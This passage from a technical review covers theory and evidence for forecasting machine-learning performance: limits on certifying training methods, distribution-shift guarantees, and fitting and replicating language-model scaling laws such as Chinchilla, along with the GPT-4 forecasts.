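The exponent comes from comparing a method that is never wrong with a defective copy, using an error threshold of 50%. The copy behaves identically unless its training data contain a certain kind of corrupted record, in which case it produces a model that is always wrong. If these records make up a share 0.69/n of the data, about half of all training sets contain at least one. The defective copy then has an average error of about 50%, so a valid test may certify it with probability at most α. But with probability 2^(−N/n), the N available examples include no corrupted record, and the test can't distinguish the two methods. Adding made-up corrupted records would not reliably expose the defect, because the corruption could take infinitely many forms. So if the test certifies the perfect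 method with probability q, it certifies the defective copy with probability at least q × 2^(−N/n). Therefore q is at most α × 2^(N/n), which is 10% when N = n and α = 5%.

A simple test comes close to the limit. It divides the data into batches of n + 1 examples, trains the method on n examples from each batch, and tries the model on the one left over. It certifies the method if the number of mistakes is too low to be plausible at an error rate of τ. Ten batches provide only ten test examples, but the limiting factor in the construction above is the number of independent training sets, because reshuffling the same records cannot reveal a kind of record that isn't among them. Luo and Barber calculate that the test's power almost equals the upper bound when each prediction counts only as right or wrong, there are few batches, and Rmax is near 100%.

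A method is stable if removing one training example changes the loss on a new example only slightly on average. If this change is assumed to shrink faster than 1/n, nearly all training sets give models with about the same error, and a held-out test of one model is enough. But if the assumption permits changes as large as 2/n (for a loss between 0 and 1), Luo and Barber prove that the limit on power is exactly the same as without the assumption. This is because the defective copy still counts as stable, although half of its training runs fail. Any given training example is corrupted with probability 0.69/n, so removing it changes the average loss by at most 0.69/n.

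A similar limit applies to comparing two methods. The power is at most about α × (1 + Δ/Δmax)^(N/n), where Δ is the true difference in average error and Δmax is the largest difference possible between any two models. If one method is better by 2 percentage points and Δmax is 100 points, a test with α at 5% needs at least 140 times as much data as one training run uses to reach 80% power. A team that trains each candidate once on nearly all its data, then tests both on the rest, learns which fitted model is better. That is enough to choose a model to deploy, but not to show that the same method would do better on another training set.

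Few researchers expect their methods to contain a hidden defect of this kind, and they are probably right. Their confidence comes from knowing how the method works, which a black-box test doesn't use. The team can also make N/n large by studying small training sets, since a million examples can be split into a hundred separate sets of 10,000. This gives good evidence about the method at 10,000 examples, but extrapolating to a million requires a further assumption. Luo and Barber leave open which mild assumptions would be enough to test a method at full size.

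### Estimating what more data would achieve

Under stronger assumptions about the data, a sample too small to train a good model can sometimes be enough to estimate how well that model would perform. *Estimating Learnability in the Sublinear Data Regime* (Kong and Valiant, 2019) shows this for linear prediction from d features. Learning a useful linear model takes on the order of d examples, but in the simplest setting, on the order of √d are enough to estimate what share of the label's variation the best linear model would explain.

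Suppose a researcher has measured 20,000 genes in each patient and wants to predict some trait. Assume the gene measurements are uncorrelated, and that they and the trait each have mean 0 and variance 1. The best linear model multiplies each measurement by a weight and adds the results, and the share of the trait's variance it explains is the sum of the squared weights. To learn the model, the researcher would have to estimate 20,000 weights, but the share explained is only one number.

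To estimate it, the researcher takes two patients, multiplies their measurements gene by gene, and adds up the products to measure how similar their genes are. The researcher then multiplies this similarity by both patients' trait values. The expected result is exactly the sum of the squared weights, because patients with similar genes tend to have similar traits only if the genes matter. The result for any one pair is extremely noisy, but n patients form n(n − 1)/2 pairs to average over. If the genes explain nothing, the average has a standard error of about √(2d)/n, or 0.1 for 2,000 patients and 20,000 genes. The researcher could therefore distinguish genes that explain half the variation from genes that explain none, with a tenth as many patients as genes. Kong and Valiant suggest using such estimates to decide which kind of data is worth collecting, or to let a buyer check the value of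 a dataset from a small sample.

The calculation requires that the researcher know how the features are correlated and that extreme values not be too common. The true relationship need not be linear, since the estimate concerns only the best linear approximation. If the correlations are unknown, the researcher can compensate by using products along chains of three or more patients, but this requires a larger sample. With certain limits on the spread of the data and the size of the weights, the required sample size grows as d^(1 − √ε) for an error of about ε, and Kong and Valiant prove that this exponent is the best possible. Without such limits, any procedure needs at least on the order of d examples to reliably distinguish a perfect linear relationship from pure noise. Their results for yes-or-no labels need stronger assumptions, including Gaussian (bell-curve) features and two equally common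 classes.

Kong and Valiant's result concerns the best model in a simple class, not the output of an arbitrary training method, so it doesn't contradict the limit on black-box tests. The result extends to linear functions of any features chosen in advance, such as squares and products of the original measurements, but it doesn't cover neural networks that learn their own features during training.

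### When the new data come from a different source

All these guarantees assume that the new examples come from the same source as the old ones. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known bound for the case where they don't, for example when a company trains a spam filter on one group's email and gives it to a new user. With high probability, every rule h in a class of VC dimension d satisfies

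target error ≤ source error + divergence + sampling term + λ.

| Term | Meaning | Can a team estimate it without labels from the new source? |
|---|---|---|
| Source error | The error of h on the old source | Yes, with a held-out test |
| Divergence | The largest gap, over all pairs of rules in the class, between how often the two disagree on old inputs and on new ones | Yes, from unlabelled inputs, though the computation may be infeasible |
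| Sampling term | An allowance for estimating the divergence from m inputs per source: 4√((2d ln(2m) + ln(2/δ))/m) | Yes, by calculation |
| λ | The lowest total that any single rule in the class can achieve when its errors on the two sources are added together | No |

The proof compares h with h*, the rule whose errors on the old and new sources add up to λ. On the new source, the error of h is at most the error of h* plus the rate at which the two rules disagree. That rate is at most their disagreement rate on the old source plus the divergence. On the old source, their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

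Suppose a hospital trains a model on its X-rays, and a second hospital has exactly the same mix of images. The radiologists at the second hospital use a different standard for diagnosing pneumonia and give 20% of the images the opposite label. The divergence is zero, but a model that makes no errors at the first hospital will be wrong on 20% of the images at the second. Any rule must disagree with one of the hospitals on each of those images, so λ is at least 20%, but the team can't discover that without labels from the second hospital.

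The terms of the domain adaptation bound that a team can estimate may also be too large to help. For a class with a VC dimension of 1,000 and a million unlabelled inputs from each source, the sampling term alone adds 68 percentage points to the bound. If the second hospital can label 1,000 randomly chosen X-rays, Hoeffding's inequality gives the model's error there to within 4.3 points with 95% confidence, without any assumption about how the hospitals differ. The domain adaptation bound is more useful for explaining what has to stay the same. Some rule in the class must work well in both places, and the rules in the class must disagree with each other about as often on the new inputs as on the old ones.

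Later work has tightened the bound without removing λ. Suppose the best rule in the class, h*, has a 10% error on both sources, which makes λ 20%. A model that matches h* on the old source gets a bound of 30% plus the divergence. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) shows that a different training objective reduces this to 20% plus the divergence. The objective requires the model to disagree with each rule in the class at most about as often as that rule is wrong on the old labels. The model therefore disagrees with h* on at most about 10% of the old source, and the bound no longer has to include the model's own training error in addition to that of h*.

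### Learners that may decline to certify themselves

The divergence is hard to compute even for simple classes. For linear classifiers, all known algorithms take time exponential in the number of features. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, avoid computing it by letting the learner refuse. The learner receives labelled examples from the old source and unlabelled ones from the new source. It either returns a classifier or rejects the new data, and it has to meet two conditions with high probability:

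- **Soundness.** If it returns a classifier, the classifier's error on the new source is at most ε.
- **Completeness.** If the new inputs have the same distribution as the old ones, it accepts. Without this condition, a learner that always refused would qualify.

This framework requires no assumption about the new inputs, but it does require that one rule in the class labels both sources correctly. When no rule does, the guarantee weakens to a constant multiple of λ, plus ε, and Klivans and colleagues prove that no learner can avoid a dependence on λ. In the X-ray case, the two hospitals have the same images, so the learner must accept under the completeness condition.

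Checking that two distributions are identical would take a number of examples exponential in the number of features, so the learner checks only averages. It compares the mean of each feature on the old and new inputs, then the mean of each product of two features, and so on up to products of k features. If any of these means differs too much, it rejects. Otherwise it fits a polynomial of degree k to the training labels and classifies new inputs by the polynomial's sign.

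This works for rules that lie between two polynomials on every input, where the average squared gap between the polynomials is small on the old data. The squared gap is itself a polynomial, so matching averages keep its average small on the new data too. The number of averages to compare rises steeply with k. For 100 features, there are about 5,000 up to degree 2 and 4.6 million up to degree 4. The old inputs must also have a convenient distribution, such as a Gaussian.

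Certification can be much harder than learning. Klivans and colleagues prove this for classes including monotone rules, in which switching a feature on never changes the answer from yes to no. With d features, ordinary learning takes roughly 2^√d time, while a learner that certifies itself on new data needs at least about 2^d. For 100 features, ignoring constants and smaller factors, ordinary learning takes about a thousand steps and self-certifying learning takes at least 10^30.

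*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gave the first efficient algorithms of this kind for neural networks. For networks with one hidden layer and smooth S-shaped units, the running time is polynomial in the number of features and in 1/ε if the training inputs are bounded and satisfy a further condition on their spread. For deeper networks with more general units, the time grows exponentially with k√k × 2^(t−1)/ε, where k is the number of units in the first hidden layer and t is the depth. With k = 100, t = 3 and ε = 0.1, that expression is 40,000, so the guarantee is far from practical for the networks that companies deploy.

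Rejecting all the new data is also wasteful if only some of the inputs are unusual. In an older framework called PQ learning, the learner may instead abstain on individual inputs. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove that with no assumption about the training inputs, an efficient learner of either kind can be converted into an efficient learner of the other. When a learner rejects a whole set of new inputs, it has found a difference between them and the training inputs. The conversion uses this difference to divide the possible inputs into regions, then abstains on the regions where new inputs are far more common than training inputs. It follows that certifying even linear classifiers without an assumption about the training inputs is at least as hard as a long-standing problem that most theorists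 believe has no efficient solution. If they are right, an efficient learner needs such an assumption unless it can ask for the labels of inputs it chooses. For learners that can, Klivans, Patel and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for linear classifiers.

The completeness condition also has a practical weakness, because it lets a learner reject new data that differ only trivially from the old. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives algorithms that must accept when the two distributions are close, and others that abstain on single inputs. The algorithms filter out new inputs in stages, each time removing a region that holds a much larger share of the new data than of the old. For some classes of rules, this cuts the running time from exponential in the number of features to polynomial, again under assumptions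 about the training inputs. All these learners need a sample of the new inputs. A hospital could therefore run one when another hospital's X-rays arrive, but could not use it to predict whether its model will still work on X-rays not yet taken.

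## Predicting the loss of a larger training run

None of these theorems gives the loss that a particular large training run will reach, so the team with two methods has to extrapolate it from its small runs.

The power laws that Cortes and colleagues fitted in 1993 related error only to the amount of training data. In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness and colleagues found that error also followed a power law in the amount of data for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. Better architectures lowered the error but did not seem to change the exponent. In *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019), Rosenfeld and colleagues related error to both model size and the amount of data in a single formula. They used small models trained on part of the data to predict the error of larger models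 trained on more.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reported that the loss of transformers falls as a power law in model size, in data and in compute, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. The network's width and depth made little difference over a wide range. According to Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, the largest model in that study had 1.5 billion parameters. Later that year OpenAI introduced GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

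### The formula and how to fit it

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, proposed a formula that many later studies have used:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

L is the final loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other five letters are constants that researchers estimate from training runs.

- **E** is the irreducible loss. Even a perfect model could not always guess the next word, because people can continue the same sentence in different ways.
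- **A/N^a** is the extra loss of a perfectly trained transformer that has only N parameters.
- **B/D^b** is the further loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text.

Adding the terms together assumes that doubling the training data lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one.

To estimate the constants, Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then looked for the constants that best matched the final losses:

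1. For any trial set of constants, compute the predicted loss of every run and subtract the logarithm of the measured loss from the logarithm of the predicted one.
2. Turn each difference into a penalty. The penalty grows with the square of the difference up to 0.001 and in proportion to it after that, so a few odd runs can't dominate the fit. With a higher cut-off, the fit followed the small runs too closely and predicted larger held-out runs poorly.
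3. Let an optimization algorithm adjust the constants to reduce the penalties. The algorithm can settle on a set that is only better than its near neighbours, so start it from 4,500 different combinations and keep the best result.

### A worked example

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the institute Epoch AI tried to repeat this fit in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They recovered 245 of the results from a chart in the original paper by reading each dot's position and converting its colour into a loss. They then left out five outliers, fitted the same formula to the remaining 240, and got noticeably different constants.

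| Constants | E | A | a | B | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 |
| The same, before rounding | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

For a model with 1 billion parameters (N) and 20 billion training tokens (D), the printed constants make N^0.34 about 1,148 and D^0.28 about 766. The forecast loss is 1.69 + 406.4/1,148 + 410.7/766 = 1.69 + 0.354 + 0.536 = 2.580. This corresponds, on average, to the uncertainty of choosing among about 13 equally likely tokens. With ten times as many parameters and tokens, which takes a hundred times the compute, the size term falls to 0.162 and the data term to 0.281, and the forecast is 2.133.

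| Constants | 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 10 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens | 1 trillion parameters, 20 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 2.580 | 2.133 | 1.801 |
| The same, before rounding | 2.531 | 2.106 | 1.795 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 2.530 | 2.131 | 1.878 |

The losses predicted from the printed and corrected constants differ by 0.050 for the smallest model but by only 0.002 for the next one. The close agreement for the second model is a coincidence, because two faults in the original fit happen to cancel there. The first is that b was rounded from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the data term about 13% too large at 100 billion tokens. The second is that the optimization algorithm stopped before it reached the best fit. One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed that this happened because the team had averaged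 the penalties over the runs instead of summing them.

Without the rounding, the original constants predict the same loss as the corrected ones at 1 billion parameters and a loss 0.025 lower at 10 billion. That difference is only about 1% of the loss, but on the corrected curve, lowering the loss by that much would take about 60% more compute. At a trillion parameters, the original constants predict a loss of 1.80, below the corrected floor of 1.82. The floor has a standard error of 0.03, so the true floor could be low enough to allow 1.80, but a team that trusted the original curve would probably get a higher loss than it expected.

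The early stop also made the original fit look far too precise. The fit implied that the best model size grows as compute raised to a power between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that an interval that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs. The original team had measured uncertainty in a standard way, by resampling its runs many times and refitting the formula to each sample. But the algorithm barely moved from its starting point each time, so all the fits gave nearly the same answer.

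### Two clean laws with opposite advice

A team can also use the formula to decide how to divide its compute between model size and data. Training takes about C = 6ND operations, so for a fixed C, a larger model gets fewer tokens. The loss is lowest when a times the size term equals b times the data term, and the best N grows as C^(b/(a + b)). If a and b are about equal, parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate.

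Kaplan and colleagues had advised training very large models on a relatively modest amount of data. In their results, the best model size grew as C^0.73. Hoffmann and colleagues got an exponent of about 0.5 by three routes:

- They compared the training curves of models of different sizes and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. This gave 0.50.
- They fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. Plotted against size, the losses at each budget formed a valley, and they fitted a parabola to find its lowest point. This gave 0.49.
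- They fitted the formula above, which gave 0.46.

A team with a thousand times more compute than before would use 155 times as many parameters and 6.5 times as many tokens under Kaplan and colleagues' exponent. With an exponent of 0.5, it would use 32 times as many of each.

Hoffmann and colleagues compared the two recommendations at 10^21 operations. They recommended a model of about 2.8 billion parameters, while the older recommendation was about 4.7 billion, and the smaller model reached the lower loss. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model from their laboratory with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, and it predicted text better on every part of a large test collection. The corrected constants imply that a good split of compute between model size and training tokens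 could have matched Gopher's loss with about half the compute.

Both groups had found smooth power laws. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement mainly to the learning rate, which researchers usually lower gradually during training. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for all their models and measured some losses partway through a run, when the learning rate was still high. Those losses were higher than the same model would have reached if the schedule had ended there, so short training looked less effective than it was. Hoffmann and colleagues also noticed that the curve bends slightly with scale, and most of the earlier study's models were small, many under 100 million parameters.

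Porian and colleagues later found other causes, described in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024). They reproduced the older result on two datasets, then made three changes that gave nearly the same law as Hoffmann and colleagues had found. They counted the computation in the network's last layer, which the older study had left out. They shortened the warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises, because it had taken up too much of the small models' training. They also tuned the optimizer settings separately for each model size. Carefully lowering the learning rate was not essential to getting this law.

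Pearce and Song, in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), traced much of the gap to how the two groups counted parameters. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the embeddings, the table of numbers that represents each token in the vocabulary. This matters most for small models, where embeddings are a larger share of the parameters. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a network 512 units wide with 8 layers has about 25 million parameters in its layers and 26 million in its embeddings. One that is 8,192 wide with 80 layers has about 64 billion in its layers and 0.4 billion in its embeddings. The larger network has about 1,280 times as many parameters in total, but 2,560 times as many if the embeddings are left out. Leaving them out therefore makes the best model size appear to grow faster with compute than it really does. When Pearce and Song simulated the newer study using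 the older study's counting method and small scale, they got an exponent close to the older one.

Checking the fit could not have revealed these problems. An untuned setting, or a missing group of parameters that matters less as models grow, changes the losses smoothly, so the distorted points still lie close to a power law.

The faulty constants of Hoffmann and colleagues also affected the recommended model size and amount of data. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, the published fit implies about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla was trained on 20 and the other two methods also gave about 20. The corrected constants imply about 20 too, and for Chinchilla's budget they give a best size of 72 billion parameters instead of 40 billion. But the loss changes little near its lowest point. On the corrected curve, choosing 40 billion would have raised the loss by only 0.003, equivalent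 to wasting about an eighth of the compute. So a forecast of the loss can be good even if the recommended model size is off by nearly half.

The best ratio is still uncertain at much larger budgets. At 10^26 operations, the corrected fit is compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that Hoffmann and colleagues' main advice holds up in practice despite the problems in the original analysis.

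### Fits that nobody else can check

Besiroglu and colleagues had to read losses from the colours of dots, and few published laws have been checked even that closely. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling, of which 45 described the trend with a power law. Most left out details needed to reproduce the fit. In their own analysis, Li and colleagues also showed that the choice of formula, training setup and fitting procedure can change a study's conclusions, including how many tokens to use per parameter. They propose a checklist for authors.

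*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech et al., 2026) reports systematic biases in the standard parabola fits. One reason may be that, under the formula, the loss curve at a fixed budget is symmetric on a logarithmic scale only when a equals b, whereas a parabola is always symmetric. If the tested sizes extend further on one side of the minimum than on the other, the parabola's lowest point will be slightly off.

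A different formula may fit better without forecasting much better. *Skaling* (2026) compared the sum used by Hoffmann and colleagues with a formula that, like Kaplan and colleagues', makes the effects of size and data depend on each other. On a large set of runs, the new formula roughly halved the error inside the fitted range (0.41 against 0.77 for the sum), but far outside it the two were almost equal (2.32 against 2.46). On a more limited selection of the same runs, the new formula was much better far outside the range, with an error of 1.57 against 9.82. The small runs a team chooses to train can therefore matter as much as the formula.

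### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

The best-known advance forecast is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI trained smaller models by the same methodology, each with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It measured their losses on its own computer code, which was not in the training data, fitted those losses with a power law in compute plus a constant, and extended the curve to GPT-4. The company made the forecast shortly after the large run began, without using any results from it. GPT-4's final loss was almost exactly on the curve.

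This was a demanding test because compute increased ten-thousandfold, so repeating the last small model's loss would have been a poor guess. If the curve for code resembled the corrected curve above, the loss above the floor would have fallen to about a fifth of its earlier value. Marin's open forecast for its Delphi models covered an increase in compute of about 300 times.

Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI also registered forecasts of how often it would solve problems from HumanEval, a programming test. It based the forecasts on models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The forecast was very accurate for the group the report shows in detail and almost as accurate for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

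The report doesn't give the model's size, its architecture, the amount of compute or the contents of the training data. The chart shows compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, and the report doesn't give the error of the loss forecast. Outsiders therefore can't refit the curve or check how well other formulas would have done. OpenAI also chose which forecasts to publish. The result is good evidence that a skilled team can forecast loss over a large range when it keeps its method fixed, but one published success can't show how often such forecasts fail.

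### Reinforcement learning

The laws above cover pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now also spend a great deal of compute on reinforcement learning. When it is used to improve reasoning, the model tries to solve problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The usual measure is the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed, which can't go above 1 and can level off well below that.

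Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of running time on a single graphics processor) to study how the pass rate grows. They fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B).

R is the pass rate after C GPU-hours, and R0 is the pass rate at the start. A is now the ceiling the curve approaches. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. At high compute the sigmoid becomes a power law with a ceiling, so choosing between the sigmoid and the power law mainly affects how the early part of a run influences the forecast.

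For their largest test, Khatri and colleagues trained a model of 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. They kept 1,000 mathematics problems out of training and had the model attempt each one 16 times at every check. They fitted the sigmoid to the results between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, skipping the start because the pass rate rises differently there. The fitted ceiling was 0.645, and the rest of the run stayed close to the curve. A power law fitted to the same points gave a ceiling of 1.0, which would mean the model eventually solves every problem. When the fit started at 5,000 GPU-hours instead, the power law's ceiling dropped to 0.74, while the sigmoid's stayed at 0.645.

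Khatri and colleagues ran a smaller version of the training three times to see how large a difference chance could produce. The fitted ceilings varied by at most 0.015 either way, and they adopted 0.02 as the margin of error, though three runs are few for estimating a spread. The margin covers variation in the estimated ceiling between runs, not forecast error, which the paper mostly shows by plotting later results against the fitted curve.

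The forecast was easier than it sounds, because most of the improvement came in the first half of the run. With the fitted constants (Cmid = 10,909 and B = 1.70), the model had made 93% of its total gain at 50,000 GPU-hours and would reach 98% at 100,000. The total gain can't be more than 0.645, so the curve predicted a rise of at most 3 percentage points over the second half. Predicting no change would have missed by about that much. A poor formula can still go badly wrong, as the power law did with its ceiling of 1.0, but doubling the compute of a single run is a much weaker test than OpenAI's factor of ten thousand. In a second test on a larger model, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve up to 16,000 GPU-hours and followed the run to 45,000, with similar success.

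The curve also assumes that training remains stable, since a sigmoid that rises towards a ceiling can't represent a collapse. Khatri and colleagues' first version of the method broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, because the model's answers grew too long and the system had to cut off more than 10% of them. The researchers therefore advise watching the share of answers cut off as a warning sign. Their accurate forecasts are for methods that had already proved stable, so a team with a new method would need some other reason to expect that it won't break down later.

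### Why the losses follow a power law

A team would have more reason to trust an extrapolation if theory explained why the loss follows a power law. In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, Bahri and colleagues derive the exponents from the geometry of the data. Suppose the examples lie on a surface with d dimensions, and a very large network fills in the gaps between them. Halving the distance between neighbouring examples takes 2^d times as many examples, which is 4 times in two dimensions and 1,024 times in ten. The error therefore falls as a power of the amount of data, with a smaller exponent when d is larger. A similar argument applies to model size when data are plentiful, because extra parameters let the network divide the surface more finely.

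Bahri and colleagues find a different exponent when model size is the limit. As a model of fixed size gets more data, the gap between its loss and the lowest loss it can reach shrinks with an exponent of 1, whatever the dimension. So even in this theory, a curve that a team measures under one kind of limit may not keep the same exponent under another.

Liu explains the exponents mainly by the design of the network, in three parts:

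- **Width.** A language model has to represent many more features of text than it has dimensions in which to store them, so their representations overlap. This is called superposition. In a space of m dimensions, the average squared overlap between random directions is 1/m, and this part of the loss falls as 1/m.
- **Depth.** Liu finds that the layers mostly make similar small corrections to the same estimate. If their errors are independent, averaging over ℓ layers reduces the squared error in proportion to 1/ℓ.
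- **Training time.** The last step of a language model turns its outputs into probabilities. When one token is much more likely than the rest, the signal for further improvement shrinks as the model gets closer to the right answer, and this part of the loss falls as one over the cube root of training time.

A model of width m and depth ℓ has roughly N = 12m²ℓ parameters. If width and depth grow together, N increases as m³, so a loss that falls as 1/m also falls as N^(−1/3). This exponent of 1/3 is close to the fitted values of 0.34 and 0.35 for model size. With a single pass through the data, training time is proportional to the number of tokens, so Liu also expects an exponent of 1/3 for data. The original fit gave 0.28 for the data exponent, and the corrected fit gave 0.37.

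Liu tested the theory by fitting separate terms for width, depth and data to about 200 of the losses recovered from the Hoffmann study. The fitted exponents were 0.98 for width, 1.2 for depth and 0.30 for data, with an average error of 0.4% in the loss. The stated uncertainty in the data exponent is 0.01, but Besiroglu and colleagues got 0.37, with an uncertainty of 0.02, using a simpler formula and a slightly larger selection of the recovered losses. The stated uncertainties are calculated as if the formula were right. Changing the formula and the selection moved the exponent by several times those uncertainties, so a close match between a theoretical exponent and a fitted one is weaker evidence for the theory than the stated uncertainties suggest.

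The theories also disagree about how much the data matter. In Bahri and colleagues' account, data with a different dimension would give a different exponent. In *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) study a toy model that predicts each word from the one before. They derive power laws from the fact that a few words are very common and most are rare, and the curves closely match experiments on two collections of real text. Liu argues that such explanations suit simpler models, and that in a language model the exponents should hardly depend on the distribution of the data. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on two other datasets, and found that the best model size grew as C^0.50 for web text and C^0.53 for computer code. This gives Liu some support, but the test is weak because the result depends only on the ratio of a to b and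 would be the same if both exponents doubled.

Neither Bahri and colleagues nor Liu can guarantee that a curve will continue at sizes nobody has tried, because their exponents hold under conditions that might fail there. Liu's 1/m law, for example, requires that the features greatly outnumber the model's dimensions. Liu can't estimate how many features language has, and relies on the observation that the overlaps keep shrinking as predicted in existing models. The theories also don't predict A, B or E, which have to be measured, so they don't remove the uncertainty about the floor that Lourie and colleagues found in their small models. Hoffmann and colleagues also saw a slight bend in their results, so small and large models give somewhat different slopes even within the range already tested.

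The exponents strongly affect how much compute is needed to lower the loss. If a team always divides its compute budget in the best way, the formula reduces to E + K/C^k, where K is a constant and k = ab/(a + b) (Lu 2026, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*). With the corrected constants, k is 0.18, so halving the loss above the floor takes about 49 times the compute. It takes 88 times with the original unrounded constants and 64 times with Liu's theoretical exponents. Liu speculates that new architectures whose layers do different work could at best raise k to 1/2, in which case four times the compute would be enough. A scaling law fitted to today's transformers would not predict the loss of such an architecture, so the team would have to start again with small runs.

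## Whether the better method in small experiments stays better at scale

A team choosing between two methods has to compare their scaling curves, which may cross. A crossover is the scale at which the method that was worse in small runs becomes the better one. Suppose both methods have an irreducible loss of 1.8. At 10^18 operations, method A's loss is 1.0 above this floor and method B's is 1.1 above. As compute C grows, A's excess loss shrinks as C^−0.10 and B's as C^−0.12.

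| Training compute (operations) | Loss of A | Loss of B |
|---|---|---|
| 10^17 | 3.059 | 3.250 |
| 10^18 | 2.800 | 2.900 |
| 10^20 | 2.431 | 2.433 |
| 10^22 | 2.198 | 2.164 |
| 10^24 | 2.051 | 2.010 |

At 10^18 operations, B needs 2.2 times as much compute as A to reach the same loss, so a researcher who can't run anything larger would probably drop B. At 10^24, A needs about six times as much compute as B.

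A second set of runs at 10^17 operations would show the gap shrinking from 0.19 there to 0.10 at 10^18. But the gap can shrink without the curves ever crossing. If B's exponent were also 0.10, the gap would shrink from 0.13 to 0.10 and then towards zero, with A always ahead. The team therefore has to estimate the exponents, and a small error in them moves the predicted crossover a long way. The curves meet at the compute C where (C/10^18)^d = 1.1, and d is the difference between the exponents. If d is 0.02, they meet at about 10^20 operations, but if d is 0.01, they meet at about 10^22. Besiroglu and colleagues had an uncertainty of 0.02 in a single exponent after fitting 240 runs.

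### Gains that grow with compute

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested whether past improvements in language-model training depended on scale. They measured each improvement by its compute-equivalent gain. A gain of 5 means the new method matches the old one with a fifth of the compute. Ho and colleagues had estimated a total gain of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, which Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace to particular innovations.

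The first experiments changed one component of a small transformer at a time, such as the activation function (the nonlinear step in each unit), the way the network represents word order, the normalisation layers, the learning-rate schedule or the optimizer. Most changes gave a gain of less than 2×. All the changes together, including the switch from LSTM (long short-term memory) networks to transformers, gave a gain of 7.9×. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7×, so the improvements partly overlapped.

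The next experiment compared scaling curves for transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million. Undoing four of the improvements made to transformers since 2017 barely changed the slope of the transformer's curve, but the LSTM's curve was clearly less steep. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4.

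Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for a 2023 compute budget, and got a total gain of 3,360-fold. The switch from LSTMs to early transformers contributed a factor of 352, and the newer advice on dividing compute between model size and data contributed a factor of 3.7. Both factors grow with compute, and together they make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, where gains that multiply can be added. At 10^16 operations, the total gain could be only about 20-fold.

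The figure for 2023 relies on extending the curves to about 100,000 times the compute used to train a 29-million-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter, which takes about 10^17 operations. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the exponents by 25% either way, the two scale-dependent factors still accounted for most of the gain. However, a better-tuned LSTM might scale better, and they point out that the field took years to find good settings for transformers. They calculated the factor of 3.7 from published scaling laws, assuming that developers had followed the older advice.

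They warn that researchers may miss the most important innovations in small experiments, because an innovation with a steeper curve can look modest at low compute. Some methods might even do worse in small runs and better in large ones, as method B does in the table. The transformer, by contrast, was already well ahead at the losses they compared, so researchers running a small experiment would have picked the right method but greatly underestimated its advantage at scale.

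### Good settings are rarer in small models

A method can also lose a small comparison because its hyperparameters were worse. Lourie and colleagues found that tuning mattered more than any other part of fitting a scaling law. With 16 configurations per size, the law was too noisy to estimate reliably. With 64 it was clear but imprecise, and they needed 256 to get it accurately.

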